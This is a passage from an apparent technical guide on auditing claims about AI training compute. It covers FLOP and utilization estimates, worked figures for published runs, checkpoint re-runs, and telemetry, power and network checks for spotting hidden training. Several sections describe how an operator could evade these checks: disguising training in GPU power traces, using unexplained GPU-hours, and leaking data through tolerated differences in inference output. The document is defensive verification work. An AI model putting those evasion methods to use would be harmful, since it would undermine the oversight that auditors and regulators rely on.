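Agreement between the hardware estimate and the model-formula estimate may not confirm either one. Engineers often calculate MFU by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the model's FLOP per token and dividing by the peak rate. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), for example, calls tokens per second the directly observed figure and derives its MFU from that. If the operator did the same, the hardware estimate already depends on the model formula, and the two estimates will agree even if the parameter count is false.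 For an independent check, the auditor needs a utilization figure from the GPUs' own counters or from power readings.

The peak rate also needs checking, because Nvidia quotes some chips' performance for "sparse" arithmetic, which skips zeros arranged in a fixed pattern. For a rack of 72 GB200 chips, the quoted 16-bit figure is 360 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or 5 × 10^15 per chip. *Format-Aware Fusion* uses the dense rate, which is half that, so using the quoted figure instead would double the estimate.

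Even careful papers contain estimates that are hard to reproduce. Heim and colleagues write that a run of 10^26 operations would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. At a peak rate of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s per GPU, that many H100s would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and roughly 38,000 would be enough for 10^26. They may have assumed a lower peak rate. An operator's report should state the peak rate, precision and utilization next to every FLOP figure so that the auditor can redo the calculation.

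### Why the two estimates disagree

Recomputation is the most familiar cause. If the example run had an HFU of 50% and an MFU of 40%, the counters would record the 10^25 operations the GPUs did, while the model formula would give only the 8 × 10^24 that the model required. With a threshold of 10^25, the run is at the limit by the first count and 20% below it by the second, so the claim has to specify which count it uses.

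The model formula also leaves out attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with the others in its context. The GPT-3 paper ignored it because it was typically under 10% of the total for models of the time. Developers now train on longer sequences, and attention takes more operations per token as sequences get longer. *ForgeTrain* (2026) counted every operation in a model with half a billion parameters and found that attention took 18.8% at a length of 4,096 tokens. Its formula would give about 65% at 32,768 tokens. The share is smaller in larger models, but the formula in *Format-Aware Fusion* still gives 22% for a model of about 8 billion parameters at 8,192 tokens.

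Those two papers also count attention differently. In most language models a token attends only to earlier tokens, so *ForgeTrain* halves the attention count. *Format-Aware Fusion* follows a common convention and counts attention in full. Halving it would lower the paper's total by about 11%. This hardly matters for a run well below a threshold, but for a run at 95% of the threshold, the auditor should commit to a formula before seeing the figures.

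Number format affects only the hardware method, because the peak rate depends on the format. An MFU is therefore meaningless unless its peak is specified. *Format-Aware Fusion* trains with 4-bit numbers but reports "BF16 MFU", which is the model's work divided by the 16-bit peak. This is a sensible way to compare speeds, and the paper makes clear that it doesn't measure utilization of the 4-bit units. But an auditor who multiplied that percentage by the 4-bit peak would overestimate the FLOP about fourfold.

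Restarts add hours without adding to the final token count, so multiplying parameters by the tokens in the finished run undercounts operations by leaving out the work repeated after a crash. Multiplying allocated hours by the MFU from an uninterrupted period overcounts them, because it treats downtime as productive.

The largest disagreements come from sparse models. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, so only the "active" parameters do any work on it. *UberWeb* (2026), which estimates training compute for a range of open models, uses the active count for such models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how much this matters. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, and its pretraining covered 23.8 trillion tokens:

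With active parameters: 6 × 23.4 × 10^9 × 23.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

With all parameters: 6 × 501.3 × 10^9 × 23.8 × 10^12 ≈ 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The second figure is 21 times the first, and it is wrong. But an operator could also make its compute use look smaller by understating the number of active parameters, so the auditor should read that number from the model's configuration file instead of accepting it from a summary.

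A pretraining formula also omits reinforcement learning, which for Beam ran on 10,500 GB300 GPUs over four weeks, or up to 7.1 million GPU-hours. If a GB300 has about the same peak 16-bit throughput as a GB200, 5% utilization over those hours would match Beam's pretraining compute, and a little over 10% would bring the total for both stages to 10^25 FLOP. The real utilization could be lower or higher, and the count also depends on whether it includes the compute used to generate the model's attempts.

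Utilization figures for reinforcement learning need care because the work runs on two groups of GPUs, and a figure may cover only one of them. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on speeding up reinforcement learning, reports MFU only for the GPUs that update the weights. That figure excludes both the operations and the capacity of the GPUs that generate attempts. If 400 of a job's 1,000 GPUs do the updates, an auditor can apply that MFU to the 400 but needs separate evidence for the other 600.

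### Published runs as a test

*Apertus* (2025), the report on the first models in the Swiss family, gives both GPU-hours and FLOP for a 70-billion-parameter model. Its developers estimate that training on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. The simple formula gives 6.3 × 10^24, about 7% less, and including attention in the count could easily account for the difference.

The main run used about 6 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's GH200, whose GPU belongs to the same generation as the H100. If the peak rate is also the same, the GPUs could have performed at most 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, so utilization averaged about 32%. An auditor who assumed 50% utilization would have calculated 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP and placed the model above the EU's threshold, although the developers' own estimate is a third below it.

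The developers acknowledge that the 6 million GPU-hours are an underestimate, because they omit the time for loading weights, early performance problems, failures and downtime. They estimate that the same run on a stable system would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, including overheads. That comes to 8.8 million GPU-hours and lowers the average utilization to 21%. The 32% applies to the hours spent training, and the 21% to the hours the scheduler would have allocated. Applying 32% to the 8.8 million GPU-hours would give 1.0 × 10^25 operations, about 50% more than the GPUs performed.

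*EngGPT2* (2026) covers a much smaller run on older A100 chips. Its developers multiplied the average FLOP/s of each phase by that phase's GPU-hours and reached 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. An auditor would still question the long-context training phase, which is listed at about 2,000 GPU-hours and took about 20 hours on up to 512 GPUs. If all 512 had run throughout, the total would be over 10,000 GPU-hours. Perhaps most of the phase used far fewer GPUs, which an allocation log could confirm. Either way, the run would fall below the legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because all the GPU-hours together would come to less than 3 × 10^23 FLOP even at full 16-bit peak.

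The most familiar examples are still two models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. The usual figures for Llama 3.1 405B are 30.84 million H100-hours, 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The model formula gives the same total: 6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25. DeepSeek-V3 is a sparse model with 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion. Its usual figures are 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million hours of pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. These don't include a FLOP total, but the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 using the active parameters.

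| Run | GPU-hours (millions) | FLOP | FLOP at full 16-bit peak | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B, main run | 6.0 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | 2.664 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 35% |
| EngGPT2, all phases | 0.25 | 5.7 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 20% |

According to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), Meta reported an MFU of 38–43% for Llama 3.1. The 35% in the table is lower, probably because the GPU-hours include downtime or later stages of training. Assuming 43% for all the hours would overstate the total operations by about a quarter.

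DeepSeek's 35% is a share of the 16-bit peak, but most of the training used 8-bit numbers. Against the 8-bit peak, it is about 17%. DeepSeek's total of 2.788 million GPU-hours also includes context extension and post-training, but it excludes earlier research and the experiments on architecture, algorithms and data that led to the final design. The total is therefore good evidence about the final run but a poor guide to how many GPU-hours DeepSeek would have had to explain in a compute balance.

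None of the four runs averaged as much as 50% of the 16-bit peak, but 50% is not a safe upper limit. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, reports an average of 558 × 10^12 FLOP/s on H100s, or 56% of the peak.

### Testing "no run above 10^25 FLOP"

Suppose the example operator claims that it did no training run above 10^25 FLOP in the 90 days. Its largest declared run used 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The 500,000 unexplained GPU-hours are too few for a separate run of 10^25 FLOP, which would need about 1.4 million even at the 8-bit peak. But they could have been an undeclared part of the declared run, such as a further stage that started from its final checkpoint, so the auditor has to count them toward that run.

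At 50% of the 16-bit peak, the unexplained hours could hold:

500,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.50 ≈ 8.9 × 10^23 FLOP

In 8-bit format they could hold twice as much. If the operator also can't prove that the 1.1 million idle hours were idle, they go into the same calculation:

| Hours treated as part of the run | Total at 50% of 16-bit peak | Total at 50% of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained, 0.5 million | 8.9 × 10^24 | 9.8 × 10^24 |
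| Unexplained and idle, 1.6 million | 1.08 × 10^25 | 1.37 × 10^25 |

On these assumptions, whether the claim holds depends on the evidence for the idle hours, though the operator needn't prove every one. The declared run is 2 × 10^24 FLOP below the threshold. At 50% of the 16-bit peak, that is 1.12 million GPU-hours, so a little over half of the idle time could go unproven. In 8-bit format, it is only 562,000 GPU-hours, and the unexplained hours already take up 500,000 of those.

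The 8-bit result leaves little margin, because the total would pass 10^25 if the unexplained hours ran at more than about 56% of the 8-bit peak. That would be unusually efficient, since DeepSeek-V3 averaged about 17% by the same measure, but an auditor shouldn't base an opinion on the assumption that nobody has done better. If the surviving telemetry or the cluster's software shows that the operator trained only in 16-bit format, the claim holds even at 100% utilization, with a total of 9.8 × 10^24.

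The same margin must also cover any error in the declared run. If the true figure for that run is 10% higher, at 8.8 × 10^24 operations, the total is still below the threshold at 50% of the 16-bit peak but not at 50% of the 8-bit peak. The auditor should combine the two errors in one calculation, because each can look harmless when checked alone. The test also assumes that the 8.2 million hours declared as inference were used for inference.

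### Why the safe utilization is high

For any claim that compute stayed below a limit, the safe assumption is the one that makes the claim hardest to satisfy. For unexplained GPU-hours, the auditor should therefore assume the highest utilization the GPUs could plausibly have reached, which gives the most operations they could have performed.

A typical utilization figure such as 35% is too low for this purpose, because an operator with something to hide has reason to use the hidden hours efficiently. *Deep Ignorance* cites an engineering handbook that puts the fastest matrix multiplication achievable on an H100 at 794.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about 80% of the official peak. Real training includes slower steps, so 80% is a reasonable ceiling for 16-bit work. At that rate, the example operator could have performed 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP in the unexplained hours, which is still consistent with its claim.

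The reason is less obvious when the auditor credits declared work. Suppose the auditor has confirmed that the 8 × 10^24 FLOP run took place but doesn't trust the log of how long it held the GPUs. The number of hours the run can explain is then:

hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × utilization)

Utilization is now in the denominator, so a lower figure explains more hours:

| Assumed utilization | GPU-hours the run explains |
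|---|---|
| 30% | 7.5 million |
| 40% | 5.6 million |
| 50% | 4.5 million |

If the run reached 50% utilization but the operator reports 40%, the operator can claim 5.6 million GPU-hours for work that took 4.5 million. It could then use the other 1.1 million for undeclared training and attribute them to the genuine run. Auditors can close this gap by assuming high utilization.

It also penalizes honest developers for inefficient runs. At 50% utilization, the FLOP in the Apertus run would account for 3.8 million GPU-hours, out of the 8.8 million that its developers think such a run realistically needs. More than half the time would be left unexplained. In a commercial audit, there is usually a better method. If the scheduler's log is tamper-evident and agrees with telemetry, the auditor can credit the hours it records and keep the formula as a cross-check. If the formula implies 15% utilization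 on a run that the engineers describe as well optimised, the auditor has good reason to open that run's records.

When the claim is a minimum, the safe assumption is low utilization instead of high. Otherwise, an operator that promised at least 10^24 FLOP of safety research could appear to meet its target by assuming 80% utilization. A contract therefore shouldn't set one default utilization for every claim.

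### Three ways to account for the total

Baker and colleagues describe three methods for comparing total compute with declared work. Their design is for agreements between states and uses measurements from sensors outside the chips. The inspector first confirms the declared workloads by other means. The methods differ in how they convert that work into a share of the total.

| | How to measure the total | How to credit declared work |
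|---|---|---|
| Option A | Count active GPU-hours | Divide the declared FLOP by a high estimate of FLOP per GPU-hour |
| Option B | Estimate all operations from power and other measurements | Multiply the declared FLOP by a low estimate of HFU ÷ MFU |
| Option C | Count active GPU-hours | Count the hours whose power or network pattern fits a confirmed workload |

Option A is the formula with utilization in the denominator. Its weakness is that nobody knows exactly the best achievable MFU for a given workload and cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating it from similar workloads or theoretical models, and they expect significant error with either method. They also suggest that the inspector help inefficient operators reach the assumed figure. A commercial auditor is unlikely to offer that help, and the operator might not want its auditor to redesign its training code.

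Option B avoids guessing the MFU but has to convert electricity use into operations. The energy per operation depends on the number format, how often the chip fetches data from memory, its temperature and its clock speed. Operations rise in proportion to clock speed, while power rises faster. As a result, one power reading may fit several different workloads, and an operator can exploit that ambiguity.

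Baker and colleagues show how an operator could account for all its servers and still hide half its work. Suppose one server can do either 100 operations of workload A or 200 of workload B, and a second can do either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator runs the 200-operation workload on each, for a total of 400, but declares the 100-operation workload on each. Baker and colleagues propose accepting only declarations that allocate work to servers efficiently, which would rule out this one.

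The ratio in option B is also a problem. The strictest assumption is that HFU equals MFU, which makes no allowance for recomputation. In the example run, the hardware performs 10^25 operations and the model accounts for 8 × 10^24, so an honest operator would be left with 2 × 10^24 unexplained operations. The operator could stop recomputing, but training would then be substantially less efficient. Option B is better suited to inference, where HFU and MFU are normally equal.

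With option C, the inspector checks whether the GPUs' power use over time, or the data moving in and out of them, matches the pattern expected for the declared workload. To find the expected pattern, the inspector can run the same workload on similar trusted hardware, or the operator can model it. The main danger is that an operator finds a way to do the work in fewer hours while keeping the same pattern for the full time. Baker and colleagues regard this attack as a possibility to investigate but don't report testing it.

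The options can support one another. For example, an operator that uses a new algorithm to beat the MFU assumed under option A may produce an unexpected pattern under option C. Options A and B are compatible for inference but not for training. Option A assumes the best achievable MFU, and engineers who want the best training MFU usually use recomputation, which makes HFU higher than MFU, while option B assumes the two are equal.

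Most commercial auditors will do something close to option C with ordinary telemetry. They take the hours in the allocation log, check that the GPUs' activity and power draw fit the type of job, and then apply option A to the few largest runs. Option B is worth doing only when the operator might have forged the GPU counters and the auditor has an independent power meter.

### Provisioning audits for cloud providers

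A cloud provider often has to account for compute without knowing what the customer did with it. Avellar and Grunewald propose a compute provisioning audit with four steps. The provider collects its allocation and billing records, converts each customer's GPU time to FLOP with the hardware method, checks the total hours against the bills, and reports the results to the US export authority or an accredited auditor twice a year.

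They rate the audit's effectiveness as medium. The audit would apply if the US limited how much compute foreign providers may supply to certain customers, but no such limit existed when they wrote. Private auditors can use the same steps today to check a contractual limit.

The weak point is the conversion to FLOP. If a provider can't measure utilization, it may infer FLOP from power or multiply the billed hours by a default utilization. Avellar and Grunewald don't propose a value for the default. Suppose the limit is 10^24 FLOP and a customer has used 600,000 H100-hours:

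| Utilization | Number format | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, the provider's default | 16-bit | 6.4 × 10^23 |
| 56%, as in *Deep Ignorance* | 16-bit | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 30% | 8-bit | 1.3 × 10^24 |

The provider would report that the customer was a third below the limit, even though a customer that used its GPUs efficiently could be well over it. Comparing the logs with the bills wouldn't catch this, because both are in GPU-hours and the error is in the conversion to operations. Providers also have a reason to prefer a low default, since it lets them sell more before a customer reaches the limit.

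A high default is safer here, for the same reason as with unexplained hours. The provider could assume 80% of the peak for the fastest number format the chip supports, unless the customer agrees to have its utilization and format measured. Customers with inefficient workloads would have a good reason to agree. Some would object that a limit calculated this way cuts customers off at a fraction of the FLOP it nominally allows. That is a real disadvantage for a customer that refuses telemetry on privacy grounds.

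A limit in GPU-hours for each type of chip would avoid the conversion. It is less precise about what the customer could have trained, but the provider can test it using only the bills and the allocation log.

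## Checking that the declared work is what the GPUs ran

The compute balance can add up even if some of its labels are false. The example operator declared 8.2 million GPU-hours of inference. If 1.4 million of them were a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the allocation log would still match the inventory, the GPUs would still have been busy, and the unexplained remainder would still be 500,000 GPU-hours. The auditor therefore has to test some of the declared work directly.

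To choose what to test, the auditor can draw random GPU-hours from the allocation log and look up the job that held each one. Drawing random jobs instead would mostly turn up small experiments. If 1.4 million of the 8.2 million inference hours have a false label, 16 random draws have a 95% chance of hitting at least one of them. If only 100,000 do, it takes about 245 draws. A hit helps only if the auditor can recognise the false label, and the tests for that vary a lot in cost:

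| Test, cheapest first | Main cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Compare run records with outputs and checkpoints | A few days of the auditor's time | Every sampled job |
| Interview staff | Staff time | The purpose of a job |
| Re-run part of a job | GPU time and saved checkpoints | The largest training runs |
| Classify work from telemetry | Frequent readings and a tested classifier | Training logged as inference |
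| Measure power or network traffic independently | Equipment, site access and follow-up of alarms | Operators that might forge their own readings |

For a claim about purpose, the two cheapest tests are also the most useful, because GPU readings can't distinguish safety research from product work.

### Outputs, checkpoints and interviews

A training job should have left checkpoints. The auditor checks the final one against the hash in the run record and confirms that the model has the declared number of parameters. A quick test of the starting and final checkpoints should show an improvement that roughly fits the declared amount of training. The auditor should also check how the final checkpoint was used. If a product run started from the final checkpoint of a "safety research" run, the operator has to explain why the research run's hours belong in the safety total.

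Inference leaves usage records and bills. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,000 tokens per GPU per second as the output of a large inference cluster. At that rate, 8.2 million GPU-hours would produce about 59 trillion tokens. If the example operator's usage records add up to only 40 trillion, about 2.6 million GPU-hours need another explanation. The servers may have been half empty at night or training a model. The rate depends heavily on the model and the hardware, so the auditor should measure it on the operator's own servers.

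Interviews work best after this comparison, when the auditor can ask about particular jobs. Two engineers on the same project, interviewed separately, should give similar accounts of a job's purpose and results. If their accounts don't match the run record, the auditor has a good reason to pay for a re-run.

### Re-running part of a training job

Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the original, so the auditor repeats a small part. Shavit took this idea from research on proving who trained a model, and Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed it into a set of tests. Adapted to an audit, it works like this:

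1. During training, the operator saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. It also records the settings, the order of the data and the random seeds (the numbers that fix the program's "random" choices).
2. The operator deposits the hash of each checkpoint with the auditor soon after saving it.
3. The auditor picks some segments at random. A segment is the training between two neighbouring checkpoints.
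4. The operator or the auditor loads the first checkpoint of each chosen segment and repeats the training on the same data in the same order.
5. The auditor compares the resulting weights with the second saved checkpoint.

The two sets of weights will rarely match exactly, because tiny differences in how GPUs round and add numbers build up over many steps. Choi and colleagues therefore allow a difference and scale it to how far the weights moved:

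error = distance between re-run and saved checkpoint ÷ average distance of the two from the starting checkpoint

If the weights moved about 10 units during the segment and the re-run ends 0.2 units from the saved checkpoint, the error is 2%. To decide how much error to accept, the auditor can repeat one segment several times and measure how much the results differ. The limit has to allow for this variation, so that honest operators pass, without being so loose that false records pass too.

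Choi and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. When they added undeclared data to one segment, the re-run exposed it, even when the added data made up only 5% of the segment and came from a different source.

The number of segments to repeat depends on how many have false records. If a run has 100 segments and 30 are false, eight segments picked at random have about a 95% chance of including at least one false one. If only two are false, the chance falls to about 15%. Choi and colleagues suggest also picking segments in which the weights moved unusually far, but they acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments could still go undetected. This matters more to someone looking for forbidden data than to a compute auditor, because a modest amount of data usually means a modest amount of compute.

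They also found a cheaper check that covers every segment. For a short time after training on a piece of text, a model predicts that text better than similar text it hasn't seen:

memorisation = average error on unseen text − error on the training text

In experiments on GPT-2 and on Pythia models with up to a billion parameters, memorisation usually peaked at the first checkpoint after the text appeared. Made-up checkpoints don't have this peak. The new checks use about 1.3% of the original training compute when run on 1% of the data. Only the re-run can reveal extra data that the operator never declared, because the new checks need the text and the auditor doesn't have it.

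An operator might invent a false training history that ends in the real final checkpoint. Choi and colleagues make this harder by having the training program derive its starting weights and data order from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing a single item then produces a completely different order. The operator has to adopt this rule before training starts, so the rule can't help with runs that started without it.

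A re-run also lets the auditor measure efficiency independently. Suppose the log shows 5,600 GPU-hours for a segment, and the re-run takes 4,500 on the same number of GPUs of the same type. Breakdowns may explain the difference in one segment, but if every segment shows the same gap, the operator may be overstating the run's hours to hide other work.

Even if a re-run matches exactly, it doesn't establish which GPUs did the original work or when. In Shavit's design, software built into each chip would save the weights held in the chip's memory at random moments and record their hash, to tie the training to that chip. A commercial auditor can get partial evidence by checking that the deposited checkpoint hashes arrived at times that fit the allocation log and telemetry.

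### What to keep for a re-run

For ordinary records, the run's first and last checkpoints are enough. Re-running chosen segments requires the checkpoints at the start and end of each one, including the optimizer state (the running averages used to adjust each update). The operator also has to keep the code, software versions, settings, seeds, data order and GPU arrangement.

Shorter segments make the re-run cheaper but use more storage. The example operator's largest run took 5.6 million GPU-hours, which cost $11.2 million at $2 an hour. Repeating eight of 100 segments would cost about $900,000. Repeating eight of 1,000 would cost about $90,000, but storing all the checkpoints would take 3,000 terabytes if each takes 3 terabytes. The operator can avoid most of that storage if the auditor chooses segments during the run. After the operator deposits the hash of a segment's second checkpoint,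 the auditor decides at random whether to keep that segment, and the operator can delete the rest. Eight segments then need at most 16 checkpoints, or 48 terabytes. As with samples of stored prompts, the operator must not learn the choice before it deposits the hash.

Few auditors own a cluster big enough to re-run a segment of a large run. Choi and colleagues suggest that the operator could re-run the segment on its own cluster and save checkpoints more often, so the auditor has to check only a small piece. Shavit proposes a neutral cluster with no outside connection, where the auditor learns whether the test passed without seeing the data. In most commercial audits, it is probably enough for the auditor to watch the re-run on the operator's premises and control which checkpoint and data the operator loads.

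If a re-run fails, the auditor should first look for a missing optimizer state or a changed software version. If the operator can't find an innocent cause, the segment's hours can't stay under their declared label, and the auditor should test more of the run.

Reinforcement learning is the largest gap in the method. Shavit and Choi et al. both say that fixing the data order in advance doesn't carry over to it, because the model generates its training data during training. An auditor could save the model's attempts and repeat the weight updates, but would also need evidence that the attempts came from that model.

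Progress on repeating inference exactly might supply that evidence. According to Cankaya and colleagues, many inference systems already give bit-for-bit identical output if the hardware, software and batch size (the number of requests the GPU handles together) are the same. In April 2026, DeepSeek published software that it says does this in a large production model with very little loss of speed. For an exact repeat, the operator has to record which requests the GPU handled together, the software versions, the arrangement of the GPUs and the random seeds. The auditor can then give the declared model a stored prompt and expect an answer identical to the recorded one, without having to agree on a tolerance for differences. These inference results don't establish that a training segment would repeat exactly.

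### Recognising training from telemetry

Re-running thousands of inference jobs is impractical, but their telemetry might reveal that some were training jobs. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) presents a classifier that uses nine of the GPU's built-in readings, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, taken once a second. It needs no access to the model, the data or the prompts.

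They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to data-centre models. The classifier correctly identified whether a 30-second window showed training in 98.2% of cases. It also worked almost perfectly on undisguised work from a type of GPU missing from its examples, as long as the examples covered the other eight.

Over five rounds, they then disguised training as other work and updated the classifier in response. The classifier averaged 95.2% accuracy against unfamiliar disguises, or 92.2% including those designed with knowledge of its internals. Detection rates for the latter were only 43% to 87%. Disguised training spread over several GPUs was much easier to catch, at 99.6% or more. This is encouraging for audits of large runs, though no test used more than eight GPUs.

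False alarms are a bigger problem in practice. The classifier mistook about 3% of other work for training. At that rate, 8.2 million GPU-hours of honest inference would produce about 250,000 flagged GPU-hours, far more than a hidden training run of 100,000, so the flagged total is not a useful test. The auditor should instead look for jobs with an unusually high share of flagged windows and examine their records.

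The minimum telemetry is also too sparse for this classifier, since a reading every 10 seconds gives only three per window. Recording all nine metrics every second on 10,000 GPUs would produce about 5.6 terabytes over 90 days before compression, which is affordable to store. An operator could instead collect these readings from a random tenth of its nodes, provided the auditor picks the nodes and changes the selection without notice.

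All these results assume that the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari say that, to monitor a company that owns its GPUs, the chips would need protected readings, signed messages to the verifier, and a way to prove that nobody had replaced the monitoring software. Without these protections, the company could invent readings or replay old ones from permitted work, and a better classifier would not fix that. When the operator rents its GPUs and the cloud provider controls the host software, the provider can collect the readings independently, so the auditor should get them from the provider.

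### Measuring the current to a GPU

To avoid trusting the operator's software, the auditor can clamp a current sensor around a GPU's power cable. The operator can then change the sensor's readings only by changing the work the GPU does.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested this on one H200, an Nvidia data-centre GPU newer than the H100. They recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, at 10 million readings a second. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. Accuracy barely changed when they kept only one reading in 256, so cheaper equipment might be good enough.

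They also recorded 680 traces of training under four kinds of disguise. When the classifier had examples of the other three, it caught at least 99% of the training under three of the four. Against the fourth, its average detection rate was somewhere between 48% and 88% (a 95% confidence interval), and an extra rule raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by between 28% and 69%, so an operator that used them would need many more GPU-hours for the same run. (Gargiulo and Kulp cite 98.2% as Rahman and Tajdari's average against unfamiliar disguises, but that figure is for their whole dataset.)

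A classifier trained elsewhere can make serious errors on ordinary work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) ran Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on new recordings. The version trained with examples of disguised training flagged every window in which the GPU was only reading prompts.

Kimpson tested a different approach, which Scher and Thiergart had described earlier. The auditor records the current while the GPU does its declared work, and the system later raises an alarm when the current differs from those recordings. The system needs no examples of hidden training, but it does need complete and honest recordings of the declared work. The experiment used one H200, a small model with 168 million parameters, and 23.4 hours of recordings. On the test day, Kimpson hid periods of training lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes among declared inference.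 The system detected all 188 scored periods, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

This is a good result for a first experiment, but the median delay leaves out 47 of the 188 cases, in which an alarm was already on when the training began. The system raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for most of that time and ran inference for only 0.475 hours. The system raised no alarms during inference, but in so short a time that is still statistically consistent with about six false alarms an hour. Even one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours would mean over 1,100 an hour at the example operator.

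An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared. In Kimpson's tests, non-AI work kept the alarm on almost continuously. A commercial operator that updates its models every few weeks would have to keep adding new recordings, and Kimpson didn't test how this burden grows with the number of declared workloads. A reference made from one short recording flagged 29% of the same declared inference on other days, so recordings from a single day weren't enough.

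### Measuring the power of a building

One meter for a whole site is much more practical than 10,000 current sensors. Auditors could use it to look for the pattern of training or to put an upper limit on how much hidden work was possible.

Large training runs alternate between heavy calculation and communication among the GPUs, often about once a second, so the GPUs' power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations, it recognised at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of power readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The strongest disguise tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the program still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per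 run. In small-scale training, that disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to get equally good results.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, so the 15-minute readings in the minimum records are too infrequent. Other equipment with a similar rhythm in its power use can also trigger the program. The main limitation is that all the power data came from a model of a data centre, so the detection rates are not a sound basis for an audit opinion until someone has tested the program at a real site.

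The second use is to ask how much extra work could fit inside the measured energy. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham assume a perfect meter and an operator that is trying to cheat. Hidden work has to pass two limits. Its energy has to be small enough to pass as part of the declared work, and it has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free:

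energy limit = h × (range of energy per declared operation ÷ energy per hidden operation) + overhead

time limit = (1 − h) × speed of hidden work relative to declared work

Here h is the share of the GPU's capacity that the declared work uses, and both limits are also shares of that capacity. On an A100, a declared 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A hidden 8-bit operation could take as little as 0.51. The range of 1.09 divided by 0.51 is about 2.14. Uncertainty about idle power adds 0.26, and the chip can do 8-bit work twice as fast as 16-bit work. The most hidden work is possible when h is 0.42:

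energy limit: 0.42 × 2.14 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

time limit: (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

In this worst case, the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the most work the GPU could have done in 16-bit format. The calculation combines several extremes that may not be possible together, but a schedule built for the study hides at least 41%. A power meter alone therefore provides very weak evidence about total compute.

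Measuring energy becomes much more useful if the auditor can also re-run the declared work, since that narrows the range of energy the work could have used. With the tightest restrictions in the paper, the hidden share falls to 5.9%. If the same share applied to the example operator's H100s, it would be about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP over the 90 days. That would rule out a separate hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, but not one of 10^24. The measurements came from one A100's built-in energy counter, so the results could be quite different on a real cluster with an outside meter.

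### Fingerprinting the network traffic

Power readings can suggest hidden work, but they don't show what it produced. The results usually have to leave the cluster to be useful, and the design by Cankaya and colleagues would require the operator to account for everything that leaves.

A device on the cluster's outside connections would hash all data going in and out and send only the hashes to the auditor, while the operator keeps the data. The auditor would later pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching data and repeat the declared work in a secure facility. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random picks have a 96% chance of including at least one. The design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust, because each side can watch the other's equipment through passive optical splitters.

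The main benefit for an auditor is that the operator couldn't choose which inputs and outputs to disclose. A commercial audit relies on the operator's own usage records to show that a server was answering customers, and those records may be incomplete.

The design has a few serious gaps. It doesn't stop undeclared work inside the cluster. It assumes that no other connection exists, which someone would have to check physically. And if the auditor tolerates small differences when repeating inference, an operator could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak up to 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Repeating inference exactly would close most of that gap. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months of work by a small group of engineers,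 but it still has to be built and tested.

A much simpler traffic check is possible today. Chat services often send each token in a separate message of around 200 bytes, so a busy inference server should send a steady stream of data out of the cluster. If a server logged as customer inference sent almost nothing, the auditor should ask what it was doing. It may have been generating synthetic data, which is also inference but should be logged under a different purpose.

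### What to require now

A commercial minimum standard should include comparing the declared work with outputs and checkpoints, and holding interviews about the largest and most unusual jobs. Both checks need only ordinary access and probably catch most careless labelling.

The standard should also require a partial re-run of the largest declared pretraining run, if the claim depends on that run's size and the operator had notice before training began. Re-running eight short segments would take $90,000 of GPU time, about 0.8% of what the example run cost. If a run has already finished without the necessary checkpoints, the auditor can only use the other tests and say so in the opinion. Telemetry classification is worth trying for choosing which jobs to investigate, but a clean result shouldn't count for much if the operator controls the readings.

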